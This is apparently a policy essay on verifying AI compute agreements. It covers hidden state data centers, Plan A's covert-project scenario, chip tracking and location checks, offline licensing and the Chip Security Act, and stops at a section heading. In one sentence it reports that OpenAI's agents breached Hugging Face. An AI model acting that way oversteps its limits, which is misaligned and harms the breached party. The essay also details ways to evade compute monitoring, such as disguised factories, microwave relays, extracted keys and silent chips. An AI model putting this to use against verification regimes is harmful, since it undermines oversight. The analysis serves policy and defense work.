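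In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. An earlier investigation of OpenAI supports him. Three outside researchers conducted it after OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. The researchers had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that those agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

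Looking for 5,000 missing chips is a much narrower job than auditing a laboratory. Six people could compare the scheduler's records with the approved budget and ask the owners of unexplained jobs to account for them, if the six had complete records and could talk to those owners freely. Neither company has announced that its evaluators make this comparison.

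## How large an AI project could a state hide?

Evaluators can look for 5,000 missing chips only in buildings they know about. A government could put its chips at a site its rivals don't know about, and it has secrecy laws and military land that no company executive can match. The United States could build such a site as easily as China could. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) recounts that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation to Congress. A government able to run such a program could also keep part of it secret.

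A hidden project needs chips, electricity, cooling, a building and staff, and all of them leave traces.

| Need | Trace | How a state could weaken the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, shipping and customs records | Buy before an agreement starts, or borrow from a cooperative company |
| Electricity | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Generate power on site |
| Cooling | Towers or chillers visible from above | Choose a building where such equipment is normal |
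| Building | Permits, company documents, construction work in satellite images | Reuse a factory or a mine |
| Staff | Changes of employer, travel, people who talk | Use fewer people, with security clearances |

### What shows from outside

Epoch AI catalogs the largest data centers by collecting candidates from public sources and checking them against permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment is the feature that best distinguishes a data center from other buildings. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a cluster that draws 10 megawatts must shed about 10 megawatts of heat.

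A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such towers normally serve much bigger buildings, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd from above. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

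A cluster of 1,000 H100e can do without cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can also photograph a site from the side, but these smaller clusters have no cooling towers for them to photograph. The state under suspicion can also close its airspace to them.

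AI projects are also hard to identify from electricity records. A data center's demand is high and steady, which is unusual for a commercial building but normal for a smelter, a paper mill or a chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An investigator with the utility's records would notice a new 10-megawatt customer but couldn't tell from the load alone that it was training AI, while a 100-kilowatt customer would be one of millions.

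Intercepting network traffic has limited use for finding a hidden AI project, because the chips mostly exchange data inside the building during training and the operators can disconnect the cluster from the internet.

### One small test

The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts rests on one program, Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), which sorts sites into data centers and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

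Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many ordinary buildings the classifier mistook for data centers. That number matters a lot in a search of a whole country. If a country has 5 million commercial buildings and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, analysts would have to rule out 5,000 ordinary buildings before they could be confident about the other flagged buildings. They would probably need a second kind of evidence, such as power records.

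Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure could also be too low. One of the four misses was a small university cluster that nobody had reason to disguise, so the test gives little indication of how well the software would detect a project that a state was trying to hide.

### Chips without a known address

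Another way to estimate the maximum size of a hidden project is to count the chips it could use. Of the 20.2 million leading chips in Epoch AI's count, 4.5 million have no named owner. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

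The bound holds only if the known owners are honest. Epoch can name the owners of 15.7 million chips, but the facilities in its catalog house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. The catalog doesn't match the other 12.7 million to a confirmed building. A government that persuaded or ordered a large cloud company to set aside 200,000 chips would not need any untraced chips. This applies particularly to the United States, whose companies own far more chips than anyone could smuggle.

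However, if a million untraced chips were spread across a thousand server rooms, a state would have to gather them to form a cluster. At about a kilowatt each, they would need a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies.

### How long would the training take?

How small a hidden site can be and still matter depends on what it has to compute. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and assume again that the chips deliver 40% of their peak speed. Then 10,000 H100s perform

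10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

and the run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 H100s it takes 29 days. At 30% efficiency the times would be 386 and 39 days.

The table gives the times at 40% efficiency for the four sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. For comparison, it includes a run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit in any of the proposed agreements. It uses their round figure of one kilowatt per H100e.

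| Cluster | Power | Visible sign, if nobody hides it | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like a supermarket's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | None that stands out | 289 days | 79 years |

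Satellites that can detect data centers drawing 10 megawatts would be quite useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run. A state that stayed at 5 megawatts would need 19 months to complete one run that broke the limit, even if no attempt failed. Satellites would be almost irrelevant to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster in a shipping container in a parking lot could exceed it in less than ten months. The proposal for this lower limit would also require monitoring of clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, and inspectors' only hope of finding clusters that small would be sales records or informants.

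### Factories and mines

Everything above assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its data centers, nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider the upper end difficult. They also say active concealment needs more research, so their conclusion is closer to a judgment than a measurement.

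The easiest disguise is probably an ordinary industrial building. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that equipment could arrive there in normal shipments and that workers coming and going would attract no attention. Building statistics suggest that cooling towers would look strange beside a 2,000-square-meter building but are common at 20,000-square-meter factories, so a state could put the cluster in a corner of a factory that size. If the factory had run an electric furnace, its power connection would already be large enough and the local utility would see little change in demand.

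A site with 100,000 H100e needs a much better disguise, because it draws at least 100 megawatts and very few factories use that much. A private power plant would keep the load out of the utility's records, and American policies that encourage data centers to generate their own electricity could make such plants less suspicious. But a gas-fired plant needs a pipeline and gives off heat of its own, which would show in satellite images.

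An underground site hides the building, but its heat still has to leave through air shafts or water. Teague and colleagues suggest a mine with its own power supply, where the excavation would pass for mining or civil engineering. Technicians could reach the machines easily. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, and dampers may prevent detection. The sensors can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they can't be used to search a whole country.

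### On the seabed

Undersea data centers already exist on a small scale. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland. Fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s in underwater capsules. They estimate that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, including its network equipment and a margin for newer chips. Existing kinds of submarine cable can carry that much power, and cooling is easier than on land. The cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares, assuming 2 megawatts per capsule, which is more than any verified capsule has used.

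The main obstacle to hiding a cluster underwater is maintenance. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Software can handle many of these interruptions by restarting the job. But optical connections also fail, and technicians fix them by unplugging, cleaning and reconnecting them, which they couldn't do in a sealed capsule without raising it. The low failure rate in Microsoft's nitrogen-filled capsule is weaker evidence than it seems, because nitrogen doesn't help much with these failures and the capsule held no AI chips. Instead of repairing failures, a state could install many spare chips and links, but that would add expense and delay.

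Once the capsules were working, they would be hard to find. In most coastal water, the current would spread the heat so that the surface warmed by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. In a sheltered bay, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, enough to stand out. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local electricity supply, and a floating microphone could probably hear them from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Wind farms and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies, so the sound would not identify a data center.

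Building the site would be much easier to notice. The capsules would require the skills of the submarine industry, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size. Satellites can follow those ships even when they switch off their transponders. But analysts would have to be watching at the right time, since a cable laid before an agreement began would not look suspicious. Teague and colleagues conclude that cheating with a mine or a disguised factory would be much easier, and the maintenance problem makes that convincing.

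### Many small sites

A state could also avoid large sites by splitting a training run across several smaller ones. The chips have to keep exchanging results, which normally means putting them in one building with very fast connections. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares a summary of what has changed. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a later version that needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth, partly because the sites send their changes in portions instead of all at once. Prime Intellect used an open-source variant of the original method to train a 10-billion-parameter model.

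That model was far smaller than the leading ones, so it is weak evidence that a state could train a frontier model this way. But a state could gain a lot from the method, because a hundred sites with 1,000 H100e each have as much compute as one site with 100,000, and each small site would look like a supermarket from above. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and every site sends a full set of changes once an hour, each site would need a connection of about 2.2 gigabits per second, which a business can buy.

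Spreading out also creates risks to secrecy. The sites have to exchange data, so the operators can no longer cut them off from all outside networks, and eavesdroppers can pick up traffic that a single site wouldn't produce. More sites also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and its connections may lead investigators to the others. A handful of sites with 10,000 to 20,000 H100e each might be a better compromise for a state that is confident it can disguise them.

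### The hidden project in Plan A

The most detailed public scenario of a state cheating in this way comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and put them in data centers that each side can inspect.

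In one branch of the story, China cheats by building a secret data center under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply electricity and cold water. The hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that the group expects to exist worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the open effort has about 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one.

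The scenario's 500,000 H100e is well below the group's median estimate of what China could hide, which is 1.5 million before any allowance for the chance that somebody later finds the site. The estimate comes from the group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the world total is 200 million H100e, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing for Plan A, gives the hidden share as 1.5%. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially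 uncertain.

These shares are much smaller than Koopmanschap and Barten's. They leave a million chips unaccounted for, which would be 5% of the present total. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI works from public information, while Plan A assumes that governments can search the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. By 2029 most of the world's compute would also be in new data centers too large to overlook. Kokotajlo puts the share in large, declarable sites at about 99% in an interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

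The estimate also assumes that China starts hiding compute only a year before an agreement, but a government that expected one could start earlier. Epoch's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is already larger than the scenario's hidden stock, although those chips have many owners and will be old by 2029. The scenario's estimate covers only Chinese cheating because the story assumes that the United States makes good decisions throughout. If the United States hid a similar share of its compute, China would find it at least as hard to detect, and that share would amount to more chips because the United States would have a larger total.

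### Is a quarter of a percent too little to matter?

Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project using only the hidden chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. A reader commenting on the Plan A announcement asked why it would take so long, since the leading companies in the story are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The agreement also makes those companies publish their research, so the cheaters could read it. The reply was that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little of it.

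A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have little compute compared with the rest of the world, but it could still carry out large training runs. At 40% efficiency, its chips would deliver 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days and one of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, in 58 days. If a certain amount of training is enough to produce a dangerous system, a project that can do that much training could produce one regardless of how many chips everyone else has.

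That amount also falls as algorithms improve. A simple calculation shows how fast this could close the gap. Let G be the open effort's research compute divided by the hidden project's, and let a be the factor by which algorithms improve each year. The hidden project can then do what the whole open effort could do at the start after

t = ln G ÷ ln a years.

With G = 200 and a = 3, the present rate that Stix and colleagues use, t is 4.8 years. Halving the pace of progress doubles t.

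| Hidden compute | Present pace (3 times a year) | Half the pace | A quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 19 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 15 years |
| 3 million H100e | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 13 years |

On this calculation, the hidden project needs more than a decade only if the agreement cuts algorithmic progress to less than half its present pace. If the project has 1.5 million H100e, the agreement must cut progress to little more than a third of its present pace. The AI Futures Project intends to slow progress by steering companies toward larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Compulsory publication is part of the method, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals get for free. But another reader reports that someone who helped write the plan has since conceded that most of the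 slowing has to come from regulation rather than publication. A critic in the same discussion doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than half, because they would struggle to tell a minor improvement from a dangerous one and to punish allies over either.

The calculation leaves out several factors that would slow the hidden project. Some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, and one reader estimates that these account for about 90% of progress. If that is right, the cheaters could make much less use of published papers. Chips also wear out. A critic suggests that most fail after about five years, and an agreement that controlled new production would make them hard to replace.

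Other omitted factors would help the hidden project. Its researchers could make discoveries and publish nothing. They might also start with a stolen or distilled copy of a leading model, which would take far less compute than starting from scratch. Some critics of Plan A worry about a fundamentally better learning algorithm that could produce a superhuman system on modest hardware. Once both governments had it, each could run it in secret, and a search for 100-megawatt sites would not find it.

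The value of a secret project also depends on what everyone else is doing. Kokotajlo's group argues that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage in Plan A, because the open projects keep advancing. Under a complete halt, the same chips might bring a great deal, because the hidden project could keep improving its algorithms until it was well ahead. A critic replies that Plan A fills the world with data centers and robots, and that a government with a slightly smarter secret AI could use it to seize some of them. The same AI would have much less to take over in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

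The group expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and better ways of monitoring data centers. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. If those tools arrive several years late, the hidden project benefits from cheaper training for those extra years, as long as its chips last.

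## Can chips be tracked after sale?

Hidden data centers would be much easier to find if somebody already knew where the chips were. Epoch AI can match only a small part of the world's 20 million leading AI chips to a confirmed building. The aim of chip tracking is to follow each chip from the factory to the place where it runs.

### From the factory to the owner

Tracking starts with a record at the factory. When testing a finished chip, the maker can store a private key in it, a secret number the chip uses to sign messages. The maker records the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signature but not forge it. This identifies a chip much better than a label does, because a dummy server can carry a serial-number sticker, as in the Super Micro case, but has no key to sign with.

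A registry lists who owns each chip and where the owner says it is. When a chip changes hands, both seller and buyer report the transfer, and a sale that only the seller reports needs an explanation. Owners would also have to report the chips they scrap, and preferably hand them over, because a smuggler could otherwise declare working chips broken. An owner could still lie about where chips are and back it up with a false lease, so somebody has to check their location, either by visiting or by measuring it from a distance.

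A registry of new chips needs the cooperation of very few companies, because the supply chain is narrow. A registrar could compare Nvidia's count of finished chips with the dies TSMC delivered and the memory Nvidia bought, so a batch missing from one company's books would probably show up in another's. Registering chips already sold would be harder, because many have passed through resellers and holders of smuggled chips have good reason not to register them.

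The old chips matter less each year if production keeps growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year and a registry covers only new chips. The registry would cover half of the stock after one year and seven-eighths after three. But the uncovered eighth would still be the same 20 million chips, including all those smuggled so far.

### Timing a reply

Location verification tests an owner's claim about where a chip is by timing the chip's answer to a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key from the factory record. A valid signature shows that the right key produced the answer, and nobody could have prepared the answer in advance because the number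 was unpredictable.

The delay then sets a maximum distance, because no signal in an optical fiber travels faster than about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. More generally,

distance ≤ 200 × (t − s) ÷ 2 km,

where t is the round trip in milliseconds and s is the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature.

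Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. Bangkok is roughly 830 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip that answers a server there in 10 milliseconds could be in southern Yunnan. A reply within 8 milliseconds would rule that out. Singapore has a wide margin. It is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, and a data center just across the border in Johor should answer a Singapore server in a millisecond or two.

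Real cables bend and routers add delay, which can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A cheat therefore can't pass the test by adding delay, though an honest operator with a poor connection may fail it. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay.

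A verifier who assumes 200 km per millisecond could underestimate the chip's distance. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave links could answer sooner than fiber would allow. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed. The 1,000 km in the example then becomes 1,500 km, and the Bangkok server must receive its answer within about 5.5 milliseconds.

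### Stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler can't defeat the timing check by placing an ordinary computer near the server to relay the challenge to China, because the chip there still has to sign it and the signal still has to make the whole journey. But if the smuggler extracts the chip's private key, the computer near the server can sign by itself, and the real chip can be anywhere. The damage depends on how keys are extracted. Opening chips in a laboratory yields one key at a time, which is slow for a shipment of thousands, whereas a software flaw that leaks keys could expose a whole generation of chips at once.

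Keeping a chip offline is an easier way to evade location verification than stealing a key. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, in storage, in transit, in a cluster kept offline for security, or in China. If an operator has 100,000 chips and 2% are normally silent, a thief could hide 2,000 chips among them, worth about $46 million at the price in the Hao Global order. Location verification therefore needs a limit on how long a chip may stay silent, and someone to check on it in person when that limit passes.

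Frequent signed checks would still have made the known schemes harder. Dummy servers would have failed immediately, and real servers that smugglers dismantled after an inspection, as described in the disputed report about DeepSeek, would soon have stopped responding. But a chip's location does not show who is renting it or what it is computing. Knowing only that a chip is within a 20-mile circle also does not show whether it is at a Chinese company licensed to own H200s or at a military institute across town.

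### Chips that need a license to run

A chip that doesn't report back is still useful to a smuggler as long as it keeps running. Offline licensing makes the chip stop unless somebody renews its license. James Petrie described a version in 2024 that would need only new firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. A regulator would issue a signed license for a particular chip and a limited amount of use. The firmware would check the signature and the chip's identity, count down the allowance as the chip runs, and stop the chip when it runs out. The owner could deliver the next license on a memory stick, so the chip would never have to go online.

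Petrie thought that existing chips could support this within about a year if they had three fairly common security features: one that blocks firmware the maker hasn't signed, one that prevents a return to older versions, and protected memory that keeps the count when the power is off. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three. Someone with physical access and expensive equipment could still defeat the system, though Petrie expected that to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A larger problem is that the holder of a smuggled H100 has no reason to install the new firmware, so the method suits chips that leave the factory with it already installed.

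The longer the license, the more computing a smuggler can get from stolen chips. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 100,000 H100s stolen just after a 90-day renewal could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP before its licenses expired. With 30-day licenses, it could perform about 10^26. Even shorter licenses would reduce this further, but they would also make it more likely that late paperwork shuts down an honest data center. The regulator would still have to decide whose licenses to renew, and a front company that had deceived the export office once could also apply for renewals, unless each one required new evidence of where the chip was.

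In 2025 Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It adds a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and enforces rules, such as a limit on the compute in a training run. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. The design would be open source, so that a buyer could look for hidden functions, and its rules could change as an agreement changed. In principle a company could then prove that it had kept to a limit without showing anyone its model. But the design needs new hardware, and the paper calls the engineering challenging. The design also can't help find chips that smugglers have already moved.

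Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's current service, Fleet Intelligence, does much less. It is an optional service that lets data center operators monitor the health of their chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and released it to all customers in 2026. An operator installs a small program on each server. Every day, or whenever the operator asks, the program has the chip measure its own firmware and sign the result. As Nvidia describes it, a remote server then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The service is free, and operators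 can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature.

The signed check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older chips, including the H100 and H200, can appear in the inventory without it. Under Epoch's assumption about the Super Micro servers, about half of the chips in those servers would have no signed check.

The location feature is harder to assess because Nvidia's technical introduction explains the signatures but not how the tool estimates location. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the tool would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would locate a chip about as well as other internet services do, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). How Nvidia measures that delay matters because the operator controls the machine the agent runs on. If Nvidia's server times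 the signed reply, a relay in Malaysia can't make a chip in China look closer than it is. But if the server times the connection and collects the signature separately, the relay can answer the timing test and forward the chip's signature later.

Some smaller details also show that the tool began as maintenance software. According to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, operators can set it to drop machines automatically after they have been offline for a chosen period. This would be awkward for an inspector, although the feature is off by default and the dropped machines stay in the inventory reports. An early version also reported duplicate serial numbers for a type of Blackwell chip, which Nvidia has fixed. A registry would have to rule out such errors before treating a duplicate as a sign of fraud.

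On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-U.S. "neoclouds," companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They would use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips for Bureau of Industry and Security audits. The rule would presumably have covered Megaspeed, but it would not cover a trader in Texas. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that declines.

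The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, a reasonable number for a pilot but about half a percent of Epoch's worldwide count and fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. This does not show that the tool withstands cheating, because most of the operators using it adopted it voluntarily to keep their machines running and had no reason to cheat. Nvidia has made the agent's code public, so outsiders can look for weaknesses, but it has not announced the result of any independent attempt to fake a chip's location.

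### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. In early December, the act was not yet law and the final wording had not appeared.

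The most recent full text is the one that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered to the House defense bill in June. Eastland's sources say the act has since undergone only minimal changes. It would require AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets these deadlines:

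| Step | Deadline | If the act becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules, and the first mechanisms required | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

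The June text of the act is looser than Senator Elizabeth Warren's description of it as tagging every chip that leaves the United States. It permits using a trusted server to time a chip's replies, but also periodic audits at the buyer's site and statements by a reliable American company that it still controls all its chips. The Commerce Department chooses which mechanisms to require and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It may, but need not, keep a registry of each exported chip's location and user, and demand the information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or shipping the chips. The text doesn't direct the department to track chips inside the United States, where Alan Hao Hsu placed the orders that led to a smuggling conviction.

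In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects to several of these choices. "Periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so operators may have time to prepare. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, half the present time. Rehman also wants the registry to be compulsory. The objections are sound, though Commerce could meet most of them without changing the law, by ordering surprise visits and moving faster than the deadlines require. The June text also weakened a provision that Rehman quotes from the March version, so that the final rule "may", rather than must, make companies report chips whose location they cannot confirm.

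The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten employees to write the rules, process licenses and prepare reports. Ten employees would be too few if Commerce also had to follow up on chips that missed a daily check. With 2 million chips abroad and one in a thousand missing the check, each employee would receive 200 alerts a day. The office expects the cost to companies to stay below $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the information they must supply on request. It excludes the mechanisms themselves because the office doesn't count the conditions of an export license as a new burden.

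### Backdoors, sabotage and lost sales

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that a hidden kill switch would give hackers a way in, writing that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a good argument against a remote off switch, which a wartime enemy would have strong reason to attack. It is much weaker against location verification, which only requires the chip to sign a number. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence can read data from a chip but can't control it, and that Nvidia chips contain no kill switch. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add location checks without making its products less secure.

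China, as a buyer, has raised the same fear. The Star reports that American calls for location verification led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors, which the company strongly denies having. Publishing the agent's code answers part of the suspicion, but a backdoor could also be in the firmware or the silicon, which customers can't easily inspect. Petrie and colleagues propose a fully open design to address this, though buyers would still have to confirm that the chip they receive matches the published design.

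The fear of sabotage is more justified for offline licensing than for location checks. Whoever issues the licenses can shut down a country's data centers by refusing renewals, and an American government might do so in a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. An agreement could require several governments to hold the power jointly, or make licenses last long enough for a buyer to find other chips, though longer licenses would also give smugglers more time. The Chip Security Act avoids most of the problem for now. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, kill switches, or features that disable a chip outside a permitted area. It does not forbid these measures either, so foreign buyers might still be wary.

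The commercial objection is that tracked chips will be harder to sell. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account. But the claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to defend after Nvidia's decision in November to require a location tool from some customers.

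Sponsors of the act reply that tracking could increase sales. *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Huizenga's office, suggests that better detection of smuggling would let the government loosen other controls and approve larger shipments to more countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes but doesn't guarantee them. It also allows a waiver, but only if Commerce finds that the tracking mechanisms unduly burden American companies and are inconsistent with national security, and shows that its existing powers can't deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. These conditions are hard to meet while Chinese suppliers have few chips to export.

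One reseller's reaction suggests that buyers will accept a good deal of tracking if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, whose company, International Computer Concepts, sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained that the November rule already adds a new layer of compliance for honest customers there. But he told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help win approval, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

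## Can inspectors tell what a data center is computing?

A chip that passes every location check could still be used for forbidden work. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a company declares that it uses the 100,000 chips at one of its sites only to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can visit the site and count the chips, but they need evidence of what the chips are computing to test the declaration.

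### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep evidence of what they compute. Developers split a large model's weights across many chips during training. At random moments, each chip's firmware would copy the chip's share of the weights to the owner's storage and keep a hash, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anybody altered the copy. The owner would also keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that explain them. They could repeat parts of the training to test whether a transcript leads to the recorded weights, and use the transcript to check whether the run broke a rule.

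Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the company owns 100,000, there is a 4% chance that a randomly chosen chip was used in the run. With an average of one snapshot every ten days, about 60 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of catching the run. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, with the same probability would take about 24,000 inspections. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

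The scheme depends on firmware that the owner cannot alter, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

### Fingerprints of the traffic

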